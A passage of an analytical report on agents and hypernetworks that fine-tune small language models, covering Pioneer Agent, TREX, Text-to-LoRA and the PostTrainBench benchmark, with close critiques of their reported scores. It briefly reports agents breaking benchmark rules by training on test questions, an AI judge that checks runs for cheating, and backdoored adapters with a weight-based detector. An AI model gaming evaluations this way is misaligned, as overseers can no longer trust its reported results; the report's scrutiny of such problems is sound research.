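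| News summaries (XSum) | Qwen3-8B | 6.9 | 17.9 | 13 |
| Chat summaries (SAMSum) | Qwen3-8B | 13.4 | 25.4 | 11 |
| Spam detection | GLiNER2 | F1 0.159 | F1 0.997 | 10 |

Summary scores measure how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. The gains range from 1.6 points for Qwen3-8B on science questions to 83.8 for spam, with F1 expressed on a 100-point scale.

The programming result is probably the most convincing of the large gains. Qwen3-8B could already follow instructions, and training it on 374 problems from a different collection raised its score from 117 to about 152 of the 164 test problems. In several other runs the starting point was again very low. The spam detector reached 0.983 in the first batch of training jobs, so nearly all of its 83.8-point gain came from having any task-specific training at all. Three further rounds, with 55 added examples, raised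 the score to 0.997.

For chat summaries, the largest single improvement came from changing the prompt. The builder replaced "summarize this dialogue" with an instruction to write one to three short sentences in the third person about the main outcome. The new prompt might have produced part of that gain without any training.

Atreja and colleagues write that the first attempt brought only 40 to 70% of the final improvement on every task. Their figures fit this for science questions with Llama and for the two kinds of summaries, but the first attempt brought about 11% of the improvement in mathematics, 3% in programming and none in general knowledge. These three runs are better evidence for the value of repeated attempts than the paper's summary, because a system that trained only once, like Prompt2Model, would have stopped with almost none of the improvement.

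All eight final scores come from the same questions the builder used to choose among its attempts, which tends to inflate the scores. This matters most for the 1.6-point gain, which was the best of 13 attempts. The paper also doesn't compare the system with a human engineer or another agent on the same tasks, so the table shows that the system works but not how well it works for its cost.

### Repairing a deployed model

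Pioneer Agent's second mode, which the company regards as its main contribution, starts from a model already in use. The builder receives a log of the model's answers, each judged by a person, a scoring program or another language model. It sorts the failures into groups and decides which of them training could fix. It then tests the deployed model on new inputs of each kind to check that each weakness is real.

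The new training set contains corrected failures, hard negatives and a sample of old training examples, which should keep the student from forgetting what it could do. Training starts again from the original model, so a mistake in one repair doesn't carry over into the next. The search has a further condition:

maximise f(π), subject to r(π) ≤ 2

where r(π) counts the regressions, the test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The limit is an absolute number. In a sample of 200 cases it tolerates an error rate of 1%, and in a sample of 2,000 only 0.1%.

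Fastino tried this mode on two deployments it had set up with public data. In one, GLiNER2 assigned each of 2,999 requests to one of 30 purposes and got 84.9% right. The builder found that the model often mistook questions beginning "how long" for questions about the time. It wrote 1,254 examples aimed at such confusions and trained a new model. The paper reports that the new model got 99.3% right.

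The 84.9% is the share of all 2,999 requests that the old model got right, while the 99.3% is the share of the old model's 453 failures that the new model got right (450). The old model scored zero on those 453 by definition. Corrected failures were also part of the training data, so the 99.3% partly measures how well the new model learned examples it had seen. Pioneer nevertheless advertises "99.3% accuracy on intent classification" in its launch announcement.

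The requests that the old model answered correctly give some independent evidence about the new model, which got 197 of a sample of 198 right. If that sample is typical, the new model would get about 13 of the 2,546 such requests in the full log wrong, and about 99.5% of the whole log right. That is an improvement on past requests, but a fair test would use new ones. When the builder added 17 more examples to fix two of the remaining errors, the score on past failures fell to 98.5%, and the builder went back to the earlier version.

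In the other deployment, GLiNER2 had to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. It reported far too many, with 11,367 false finds and 1,890 misses. The builder added many passages without names to the training data, switched to a larger version of GLiNER2, and raised the confidence needed to report a name from the usual 0.5 to 0.99. F1 rose from 0.345 to 0.810. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the three changes, so it is unclear how much of the gain required new training data. One LoRA model also failed to run because of repeated server errors, and the builder switched to full fine-tuning without help.

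### Training on bad logs

Real logs contain mistakes, and training on them can make a model worse. To study this, Fastino built AdaptFT-Bench, a set of seven scenarios with artificial logs. Some of the noise, such as typos, is harmless because the right answer stays the same. Other entries are poisonous, such as a math problem in which "bought" has become "didn't buy" but the answer still assumes a purchase. The share of poisonous entries rises from 15% to 25% and then 40% over three stages.

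Pioneer Agent removes entries that it judges poisonous and may train twice per stage. It keeps the old model if the new one is worse, so its scores cannot fall from one stage to the next. The comparison method, naive retraining, trains once per stage on all its data and always deploys the result. Those data include uncorrected wrong answers, as well as wrong corrections for about half of the poisonous entries.

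Across all seven scenarios, naive retraining lost at most 6.9 points from start to finish, for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, although the abstract says it "degrades by up to 43 points". The 43 points are the gap on TriviaQA between the final scores of Pioneer Agent (76.1%) and naive retraining (33.1%). Most of that gap, 39.5 points, already existed after training on clean data, and naive retraining lost only 0.9 points from its starting score of 34.0%. Bad logs did harm in most scenarios, but on ARC-Challenge the naively retrained model gained 2.9 points.

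In a more controlled experiment, every entry had the right answer, so only the choice of training examples differed. On 572 mathematics problems, Pioneer Agent's student scored 72.2%, while naive retraining reached 64.4% at best. A student trained only on clean examples scored 71.2%, about six problems fewer than Pioneer Agent's, which is too small a difference to mean much. The clean-only student did slightly better on the noisy problems, with 62.6% against 61.7%, which doesn't support Atreja and colleagues' suggestion that some exposure to harmless noise makes a student more robust. Pioneer Agent's advantage over naive retraining seems to come mainly from keeping bad entries out.

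### Costs and failures

Fastino estimates that the runs cost between $3.48 and $54.98 each. The ARC-Challenge run with Llama took 12 hours and cost about $36, two thirds of it for Claude. The most expensive run cost about as much as 22 minutes of an engineer's time at the $150 an hour the paper assumes. The agent seems very likely to be cheaper than an engineer, although nobody timed one on the same tasks. Atreja and colleagues concede that a person may be more efficient when the data are clean and the task is simple.

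Most runs improved for two to four attempts and then began to overfit, so later attempts cost money with little benefit. In the general-knowledge run, the builder attributed 89% of the remaining errors to gaps in the 3-billion-parameter model's factual knowledge, and stopped.

One failure is more worrying for a system meant to run unattended. During a run in repair mode, accuracy dropped to 11% because the model was tested without the system prompt that the instructions required. The fault was in the measurement, so the model itself may have been fine. A drop to 11% is easy to notice, but a similar mistake that raised a score by five points might be missed.

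The system also depends on reliable judgments of a deployed model's answers, which many companies don't collect. Fastino ran every test on its own platform. It has published summaries of six runs but not the raw logs, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone intervened.

### TREX and the comparison with experts

Another system from April 2026, built by researchers without Fastino's commercial interest, reached similar results. *TREX* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the builder's work between two modules. The Researcher reads papers, looks for datasets and plans each experiment. The Executor, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes the code and runs the training on a computing cluster. The system organises its experiments as a tree and selects the next one with a rule much like Pioneer Agent's. Each plan usually covers three to five training runs, and each task allows up to 20 rounds.

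The researchers, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, also assembled FT-Bench, a set of ten tasks that include writing clinical notes, designing molecules and answering questions on Chinese law. The student was Qwen3-1.7B on every task. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as Researcher, TREX improved the student on all ten. On five of them, the student scored higher than Qwen3-235B, which has well over a hundred times as many parameters but had no task-specific training. All five of those tasks came with a ready-made training set. On computer science questions, where TREX had to build a training set from scratch, the student improved only from 53.2% to 58.1%, while the large model scored 85.3%.

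TREX's gains look largest when Ma and colleagues express them as a percentage of the initial performance gap between the small and large models. For clinical notes, the gain is 849% of that gap, mainly because the gap was only 0.035.

TREX's developers compared it with models tuned by human experts on two of the ten tasks. In molecule design, TREX raised its student's score by 0.498, whereas the experts had raised two Llama models by 0.189 and 0.139. In finance, TREX gained 0.205 and the experts' best method gained 0.207. However, the experts used different base models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and a gain depends on the model's starting score. In molecule design, TREX also began with 90,000 training examples from a collection those same experts had built. The comparison therefore shows that an agent can make good use of experts' data, but not that it can replace the experts.

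After the starting round, 38 of TREX's 200 experiments improved on earlier results with Gemini 3 Pro as Researcher, and 17 of 200 did with an open Qwen model in that role. In both cases, the large majority of experiments changed the data rather than the training method. *AutoSFT* (2026), a paper on a later system, describes the same tendency. The first version of that system used a single agent, which learned only to adjust the proportions of different kinds of examples.

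One of TREX's published plans also shows why someone should check an agent's reasoning about contamination. For its fourth experiment on molecules, the Researcher proposed taking 10,000 training examples from a public collection of roughly 250,000. It stated that these did not overlap with the test set because the test molecules were sampled independently from the same collection. But independent sampling does not prevent overlap, and a random draw of this size would be expected to include about 4% of the test molecules. Any overlap probably had little effect on the score, since the test requires more than recalling a molecule.

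### Who makes the six decisions

| Decision | Who makes it in Pioneer Agent |
|---|---|
| Task | The user, in a written description |
| Data | The builder, under Fastino's rules on the mix of examples |
| Measure of success | Mostly the builder, unless the user names a metric or a known benchmark |
| Base model | The user or the builder, from the families that Fastino supports |
| Running the training | The builder, within limits on time and turns |
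| Approving release | The user for a new model; possibly the system for a repaired one |

Pioneer Agent automates more of the work than Prompt2Model, whose users still had to pick a dataset and its columns. The largest change is that the builder controls how success is measured. It writes or downloads the test, chooses how to score it and may lower the passing mark. This freedom was limited in the published experiments, because most tasks were well-known benchmarks with established scoring methods. A company with an unusual task would rely much more on the builder's criteria for a good answer. In a later article about the research, Pioneer promises improvement to any team that can "define what good looks like", which leaves at least part of this decision with the user.

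It is less clear whether a person has to approve a new model before its release. Pioneer's *Adaptive Inference*, a page in the product's documentation, describes a loop that trains a new version, evaluates it and puts it into use without any action by the user. Another version of the page mentions automatic promotion in its summary, but further down it describes a system that "helps you" promote the new model. Pioneer promises on its website that an update goes out only if it does better on the user's own tests. According to the documentation's overview, Pioneer also produces a report on each retraining run, with the training data, the changes in scores and the stages of the rollout. A person could use this report to review an update, but if promotion is automatic, customers may already be using the new model by the time anyone reads the report.

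## Text-to-LoRA: producing a specialist without a training run

Pioneer Agent and TREX train a student for every new task, often ten times or more. In June 2025, Sakana AI published a method that skips this training (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, *Text-to-LoRA*). A user describes the task in plain language, and a second network outputs the weights of a LoRA adapter that specialises an existing language model. Producing an adapter takes less than a second, according to Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA*.

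A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Zhyper* (2025) credits the idea to a 2016 paper by Ha and colleagues. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) had already presented a system that generated an earlier kind of adapter from written descriptions.

### From a description to an adapter

Text-to-LoRA produces an adapter in four steps:

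1. An existing text encoder turns the task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The program adds numbers that identify one weight matrix in the base model, by its layer and by its function within the layer (its module).
3. The hypernetwork outputs the two small matrices, A and B, that make up the adapter for that weight matrix.
4. It does the same for all the other chosen matrices in one batch, and the program loads the finished adapter into the base model.

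In symbols, the hypernetwork H computes

(A, B) = H(d, m, l)

for a description d, a module m and a layer l.

The hypernetwork is small, but it has to output many numbers, such as the 65,536 in a rank-8 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. A last layer that took in 512 numbers and produced all 65,536 at once would need about 34 million parameters. If that layer produced one row of A or one column of B at a time, it would need about 2 million. Charakorn and colleagues built three versions that divide the output differently. The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training* gives their sizes as 55, 34 and 5 million parameters.

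### Two ways to train the hypernetwork

One way to train the hypernetwork is to have it copy existing adapters. Researchers first train an ordinary adapter for each of many tasks. They then give the hypernetwork each task's description and adjust it until its output is close to that task's adapter.

The other way uses the tasks' own examples. The hypernetwork generates an adapter from the description, the base model answers a question with that adapter in place, and the training program compares the answer with the correct one. The goal is

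maximise Σ_d Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ log P(y | x, W + BA), with (A, B) = H(d)

where each x is an input for the task described by d, and y is the desired output. This is the goal of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, summed over many tasks. But training changes the parameters of H, while the base model stays fixed and A and B are only intermediate results.

The two methods differ most on tasks the hypernetwork hasn't seen in training. For tasks it has seen, a hypernetwork that copies adapters stores them in compressed form. Charakorn and colleagues trained one on nine adapters, and its copies matched the originals' scores. This saves storage, but a user could have loaded the original adapter instead. An unseen task has no original to copy, so the hypernetwork has to generate an adapter from what it learned about other tasks. The Decoder reported that learning from examples worked better on unseen tasks, with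 an average score of 66.3% against 61.8% for copying.

### Scores on unseen tasks

For the main experiment, Sakana AI's researchers trained the hypernetwork on 479 tasks from a public collection. The base model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions. *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the average accuracy on ten benchmarks, and on eight of them for which the researchers also had benchmark-specific adapters.

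| Mistral-7B-Instruct with | Ten benchmarks | Eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| No adapter, task description in the prompt | 60.6% | – |
| One general adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3% | 71.9% |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7% | 73.9% |
| A separate adapter trained for each benchmark | – | 75.8% |

The Decoder reported that Text-to-LoRA reached about 98% of the performance of the separately trained adapters, but that figure includes what the base model could already do. Separate training added 15.8 points on the eight benchmarks, and Text-to-LoRA added 13.9, or 88% as much. That is still impressive for a method that uses no examples of the new task.

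Tailoring the adapter to the task accounts for only a small part of the gain. The general adapter, which is the same for every benchmark, gained 11.9 of the 13.9 points. On the ten benchmarks, it gained 10.5 of Text-to-LoRA's 11.9 points. A company with one general adapter would therefore gain only about one or two points on average by switching to Text-to-LoRA, although the gain could be larger on an unusual task. Some of the general adapter's gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format, as in Pioneer Agent's first attempts at ARC-Challenge.

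The description has some effect, since scores fell when Charakorn and colleagues used descriptions that didn't match the benchmark. Training the hypernetwork on more tasks improved its performance on unseen ones. The Decoder reported that vague descriptions hurt performance and that the method did worse on complex tasks unlike those in training. On a word problem about counting sheep, adapters generated from precise descriptions led to the right answer, but one from a generic description did not. A user who writes a poor description still gets an adapter, with no warning that it is a bad one.

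### Drag-and-Drop LLMs

*Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month, presents a system that starts from sample questions instead of a description. Liang, Tang and colleagues reason that an adapter is "a *function of its training data*", so a network might learn to produce the adapter directly from the data. Their generator takes a batch of 32 to 128 questions from the new task, without answers. A text encoder turns the questions into embeddings, and a second network expands these into a full adapter.

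To train the generator, Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned adapters on several datasets and saved many versions of each. They then repeatedly paired a random batch of questions with a random saved adapter from the same dataset, and trained the generator to reproduce the adapter's weights. For each common-sense reasoning test, they left out one of seven datasets and trained on the other six.

The generated adapters scored 21 points higher on average than the "training LoRAs", but those were trained on other datasets, which can make a model worse at the test. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the unadapted model scored 64.4%, the training LoRAs averaged 42.9%, and the generated adapter scored 66.3%. The paper reports a gain of 23.4 points on this test, but the gain over the unadapted model is only 1.9 points. That gain was larger on ARC-Challenge, where the score rose from 38.3% to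 51.6%.

Some of the other scores are close to chance. The generated adapters got 50.0% on WinoGrande, which has two options per question, and 25.9% on HellaSwag, which has four. They got 44.9% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. These scores are higher than those of the training LoRAs, but too low to be useful in a product.

Liang and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge itself. The generated adapter beat one fine-tuned for about 75 steps, which scored 40.7%, but did slightly worse than one fine-tuned for 300 steps. Once the generator existed, producing an adapter was up to 12,000 times faster than fine-tuning one. The generator also needs varied training datasets. With six, it beat the training LoRAs by an average of 12.1 points, but with only two it fell 1.4 points behind them.

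### Attempts to reproduce and improve the method

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct check on Text-to-LoRA in *LoRAGen*, where they built their own version to compare with a new method. Their version is trained to copy adapters, so it corresponds to the weaker of Sakana AI's two training methods.

| Test | No adapter | Text-to-LoRA, rebuilt | LoRAGen | Adapter trained for each task |
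|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven seen tasks, FLAN-T5-Large | 36.8% | 88.7% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Eight seen tasks, Gemma-2-2B | 68.8% | 69.2% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Six unseen tasks, FLAN-T5-Large | 34.7% | 35.2% | 40.2% | 96.0% |

The last figure in the bottom row is the average of the trained adapters' scores on the same six tasks. On unseen tasks, the rebuilt Text-to-LoRA gained half a point. On Gemma it gained almost nothing even on tasks it had seen, which conflicts with Sakana AI's finding that copied adapters match their originals. This suggests that the copying method is fragile, but it is not a clean failure to replicate, because Huang and colleagues used different base models and had an interest in a competing method doing poorly. They also did not test the version trained on task examples.

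Huang and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Only the product BA affects the base model, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. If every number in A doubles and every number in B halves, the adapter works exactly as before. But when a hypernetwork is trained to copy the original A and B, producing the new pair gives a large error. In a library of 112 adapters, tasks with more similar descriptions tended to have more similar products BA, but not more similar A and B matrices.

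LoRAGen therefore compares the products. During training, it checks whether the generated change points in the same direction as the original and whether its strongest components are the right size. These measures raised the score on unseen tasks from 36.6% to 40.2%. Even so, LoRAGen gained only 5.5 of the roughly 61 points that training on the tasks would have gained. These tasks seem much harder to handle from a description than Sakana AI's benchmarks, which is a reason not to expect 88% of the benefit on every new task.

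Other researchers have made the hypernetwork larger. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHINE* that reusing one small network for every part of an adapter limits the method to simple tasks, because the network generates each part independently. In their design, the language model processes the input text, and another network passes information between all layers before producing the adapter. They trained it on 6 billion tokens. SHINE mainly stores a document's content in an adapter so that the model can answer questions about it. Its good results therefore don't show that it would also produce better specialists from a short description.

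*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.5 points for a single generated update when the hypernetwork grew from about 25 million to 1 billion parameters. At that size, the hypernetwork was no longer small relative to the base model, which had 4 billion parameters. *Parametric Skills* (2026) applies the approach to agents, turning written descriptions of software-engineering skills into adapters.

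### What people still supply

Text-to-LoRA specialises a model but doesn't make it smaller. The result is still Mistral-7B with an adapter, which takes about as much compute to run as Mistral-7B alone, so it could not replace Aizip's tiny keyword spotters. A company that wants a 1-billion-parameter specialist must start from a base model of that size and have a hypernetwork trained for it.

People also built and trained the hypernetwork, and their choice of the 479 tasks, the base model and the training method affects every adapter it produces. According to Sakana AI, this training only has to be done once. It can still take considerable resources, since a method that copies adapters first needs a library of them. *Nonlinearity as Rank* (2026) estimates that LoRAGen's generator takes up as much storage as about 245 compact adapters trained separately, not counting that library. Someone with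 a few tasks and some examples for each would probably do better to train the adapters directly.

Of the six decisions, Text-to-LoRA leaves the first to the user, who chooses the task by describing it, and the base model is fixed in advance. A new task requires no decisions about data or running the training, because it has no dataset or training run. No builder tests the result, so the user has to decide how to measure success and whether to release the model. Text-to-LoRA is much faster than Pioneer Agent but automates less of the process. Pioneer Agent at least sets aside a test before it starts.

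### Reviewing a model that has no dataset

Reviewers can check a dataset before anyone uses the model trained on it. Such checks exposed the repetitive requests in Prompt2Model's data and the silent clips in Gan and Li's. Reading the data can expose wrong labels, missing cases and contamination, though it won't reveal every trait that a student model may pick up from it.

A generated adapter has no training dataset of its own. A reviewer can read the description it was generated from and inspect the 479 tasks used to train the hypernetwork. Those tasks are worth inspecting once, because a fault in them could affect many adapters. But if an adapter mishandles refund requests and none of the tasks involved refunds, the reviewer won't find the reason there, or a faulty example to remove. The reviewer then has to test the adapter's behaviour or study its weights.

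Testing an adapter's behaviour requires examples with known answers, but Text-to-LoRA lets users generate an adapter without any. Sakana AI's *Text-to-LoRA* page presents the method as a way for non-technical users to specialise a model using plain language. These users may have no test set and may judge the adapter by trying a few questions. Collecting a few hundred labelled examples would take far longer than generating the adapter, and users who had those examples could also train an adapter in the ordinary way.

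Behavioural tests can also miss a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that doesn't run the model. It uses 20 statistics calculated from an adapter's weights to describe how the change to the base model is spread over different directions. A simple classifier then labels the adapter as harmless or poisoned, and it labelled every test adapter correctly in three model families.

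That result may not carry over to generated adapters. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that adapters from SHINE and from Doc-to-LoRA, Sakana AI's later system for documents, concentrate their changes in fewer directions than fine-tuned adapters do. Generated adapters for different documents also resemble each other much more than fine-tuned ones do. A classifier that learned what is normal from fine-tuned adapters could therefore raise false alarms or miss a real backdoor. Someone would have to test it on generated adapters, including deliberately poisoned ones, before relying on it.

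Either kind of review also needs a fixed model to examine. LoRAGen starts from random noise, so the same description can produce a different adapter each time. A reviewer would therefore have to approve a saved file instead of a description. *MoEGen* (2026) generates a new adapter for each input, and in *vSFT* (2026) an agent updates its weights during use in response to a supervisor's comments. A reviewer of these systems would have to test the hypernetwork on a wide range of inputs, because the specialist may not exist until a user sends a request.

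## PostTrainBench: how well agents train small models

The developers of Pioneer Agent, TREX and Text-to-LoRA each tested their own system, mostly on tasks they chose, so nobody can rank the three by their published scores. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test in March 2026. It gave agents from several companies the same small models, hardware and deadline. Most of the researchers work at institutes in Tübingen, Germany.

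### The set-up

In each run, the agent has to raise one base model's score on one test. The four base models are Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 billion, SmolLM3 with 3 billion and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. With seven tests, this makes 28 pairs. The agent gets ten hours, internet access and a computer with a single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work. It gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings, and is told not to ask anyone for feedback.

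The agent may not train on the test's questions or answers, change the testing program, or submit anything except a model it fine-tuned from the one provided. Another AI agent reads the code from each run to check for cheating. If it finds any, the run receives the untrained model's score.

However, the agent may run the real test during its ten hours, and the judge's instructions allow it to look at the questions. The agent therefore chooses among its attempts using the same questions that determine its final score, as in Pioneer Agent's cold-start runs. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) covers 1,338 runs on four base models and seven tests. Agents trained an average of 3.82 times and ran 13.80 evaluations per run. Many of these evaluations use only part of a test, but the final scores are probably still somewhat too high, especially on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition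 with only 30 problems.

### What the weighting favours

Rank and colleagues average an agent's scores on each test over the four base models, then combine the seven averages with these weights:

wᵢ = 1 / (oᵢ − uᵢ), divided by the sum of all seven w

Here uᵢ is the untrained base models' average score on test i, and oᵢ is the average score of the official versions, which the models' makers trained to follow instructions. On AIME the official versions lead by 27.5 points, which gives a weight of 22.7%. On function calling, where a model must write a correct command for a piece of software, they lead by 83.5 points, and the weight is 7.5%.

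Rank and colleagues note that this counts harder tests more heavily, and per percentage point it does. One more correct answer on AIME adds as much to a model's overall score as ten percentage points on function calling. But an agent's gain on each test is also divided by the size of the gap on that test, so the formula simplifies to

overall score = 7.5 + 43.6 × (average share of the gap closed)

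where 7.5 is the untrained models' overall score and 43.6 is the distance from there to the official versions' 51.1. Closing the whole gap on any one test adds 43.6 / 7 = 6.2 points. An agent that teaches a model the format of a function call can therefore gain as much as one that teaches it competition mathematics, which is far harder.

### The scores of March 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was the best of the agents in the paper. All figures in the table are percentages.

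| Test | Weight | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 22.7 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 22.5 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench-Easy) | 18.4 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 10.6 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
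| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.4 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-Writing) | 9.0 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Overall | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the untrained score and closed a little over a third of the gap to the official versions. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the score to 18.1%. Only five of the 22 agent configurations scored higher.

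Opus 4.6's lead over simple prompting comes entirely from function calling. Without that test, and with the other weights scaled up to total 100%, the prompted models score 19.4% and the ones Opus 4.6 trained score 18.9%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the agents, because the models they train have to answer most tests without examples and in a fixed conversation format. It still suggests that much of the training taught the models how to give answers rather than how to work them out, as in Pioneer Agent's first attempts at ARC-Challenge. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach the 30% range just by teaching the models to follow instructions and use the right format.

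The function-calling scores also vary widely between runs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, averaged 30.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points, so the models it trained must have learned the skill in some runs and almost nothing in others. Agents broke the rules in some runs, including by training on function-calling test questions, which is another reason to treat these scores with caution.

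Newer models did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. Weaker agents often failed to train anything. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended without a usable model, and it scored 7.4%, slightly below the score with no training. Its model fees were about $910, apparently for all 28 pairs.

### Three wins over the official versions

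| Base model and test | Trained by an agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, function calling | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B, function calling | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B, graduate-level science | 33% | 31% |

GPT-5.1 Codex Max achieved the first of these results. The SmolLM3 result is perhaps more surprising, because Hugging Face had trained the official version to use tools. The science result is weak evidence, because GPQA has 448 questions and a two-point difference on a test of that size could easily be due to chance. Rank and colleagues also selected these cases from hundreds of runs, which favours lucky runs.

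The official versions took thousands of GPU-hours to train, compared with ten for each agent. But the official versions were meant to chat, reason, write code, handle many languages and decline harmful requests. Training for one of these abilities can weaken another, so their makers had to compromise. The agent could spend all its training on one skill and match its data to the exact format of the test. Its score would not drop if the model got worse at everything else.

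Ten hours also doesn't include all the work behind the agents' results. The agents mostly used public datasets that other people had assembled, and they started from base models that had already acquired most of their knowledge and language in a far more expensive stage of training. A fairer comparison would be with an engineer given the same ten hours, chip and single target, but Rank and colleagues did not include one.

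### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions, the task in HumanEval:

1. The agent wrote a list of seven steps, checked the clock and the chip, and tested the untrained model on 20 problems. It solved none.
2. It searched the web for a known collection of programming exercises and wrote a program to train a LoRA adapter. It added a filter that removed any exercise defining a function with one of more than 70 names from the test.
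3. It started two passes through 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the training was 38% complete and ran into a time limit.
4. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass. This time the training finished.
5. The new model would not load. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and needs an extra configuration file, which it downloaded. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems.
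6. The agent trained again, with two passes through 30,000 examples, and reached 37.3%. It saved this version as its final model.

The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees. Rank and colleagues assume the chip costs $2.50 to $3 an hour, which adds $23 to $28 for computing time.

The agent handled the missing file well, but it lost more than half of its working time to a training job that could not have finished in time, since at its speed it needed nearly 15 hours. An engineer who checked the progress bar after ten minutes would probably have stopped it. The filter was a sensible precaution, but it would miss a test problem with a renamed function.

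For comparison with Gemma-3-4B's final score, Google's own version solves 69.5% of HumanEval, according to the baselines in *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on a later training agent. Putting examples in the base model's prompt left it at 0.5%, so the improvement here required training.

### The methods agents chose

The agents could use any training method but nearly always chose supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always after a round of supervised fine-tuning and with rewards for correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. On one task, one agent tried training on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents differed more in how often they used LoRA. GPT-5.3 Codex used it almost every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed all of the model's parameters in about two thirds of cases.

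The agents revised their data and settings rather than switching methods. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training program for each task. In one run reported in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running Claude as an agent, trained four versions in four hours and raised a model's score on school mathematics from 10% to 65%. The paper concludes that leading agents reliably carry out their chosen plan and that something else mainly limits their scores. The choice of plan is a plausible limit, since the agents rarely tried anything but supervised fine-tuning.

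Some researchers are now working on these weaknesses. Chen, Yang and colleagues built Agent² RL-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can engineer reinforcement learning for other agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), which cites the benchmark, is about training agents to be better at post-training models.

### More time and more thinking

After one hour, the small models trained by the agents averaged roughly 10 to 12%. Opus 4.5's scores levelled off after about five hours, whereas GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour. Even in the normal ten-hour runs, some agents quit after two or three hours.

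A simple remedy for stopping early is to tell the agent to continue. PostTrainBench's website has separate entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in which a person did this whenever the agent stopped early. The standard rules permit no human interaction, as Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page also notes, so these entries need to be treated separately.

Longer reasoning had mixed effects. A higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8% to 17.8% but used 2.8 times as many tokens. The same change lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score from 19.7% to 17.2%. Rank and colleagues suspect that the longer reasoning filled that model's context, so it had to compress its notes more often.

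The program that connects the model to its tools can matter even more. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex program and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, though the OpenCode figure comes from a single run. For Opus 4.5, the choice of program made almost no difference.

### AutoTrainess

If the surrounding program matters that much, one designed for training models should help. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, June 2026) presents such a program, which gives the agent tools and written procedures for preparing data, training, testing and keeping a log. The agent must do a small trial run before a long one, a rule that might have prevented Opus 4.5's lost hours. It must also use one particular training program, even when that program causes errors. After each attempt, it records what it changed, what happened and what it will do next.

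| Agent | Ordinary tools | With AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.21% | 26.94% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71% | 23.35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13% | 19.58% |

All three agents improved with AutoTrainess. Using it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored almost as high as GPT-5.4 did with ordinary tools in the same program, so giving a weaker model good procedures may be the cheapest way to get a better score. But the gains were uneven, and GPT-5.4 in Codex gained 8.8 points when it trained the smaller Qwen3 model but lost one point when it trained Gemma.

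Absolute scores can't be compared between the two papers. Yu and colleagues used an H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip, yet GPT-5.4 with ordinary tools scored 23.21% in their tests and 20.2% in Rank and colleagues' tests. This three-point difference is nearly as large as the 3.7 points GPT-5.4 gained from AutoTrainess.

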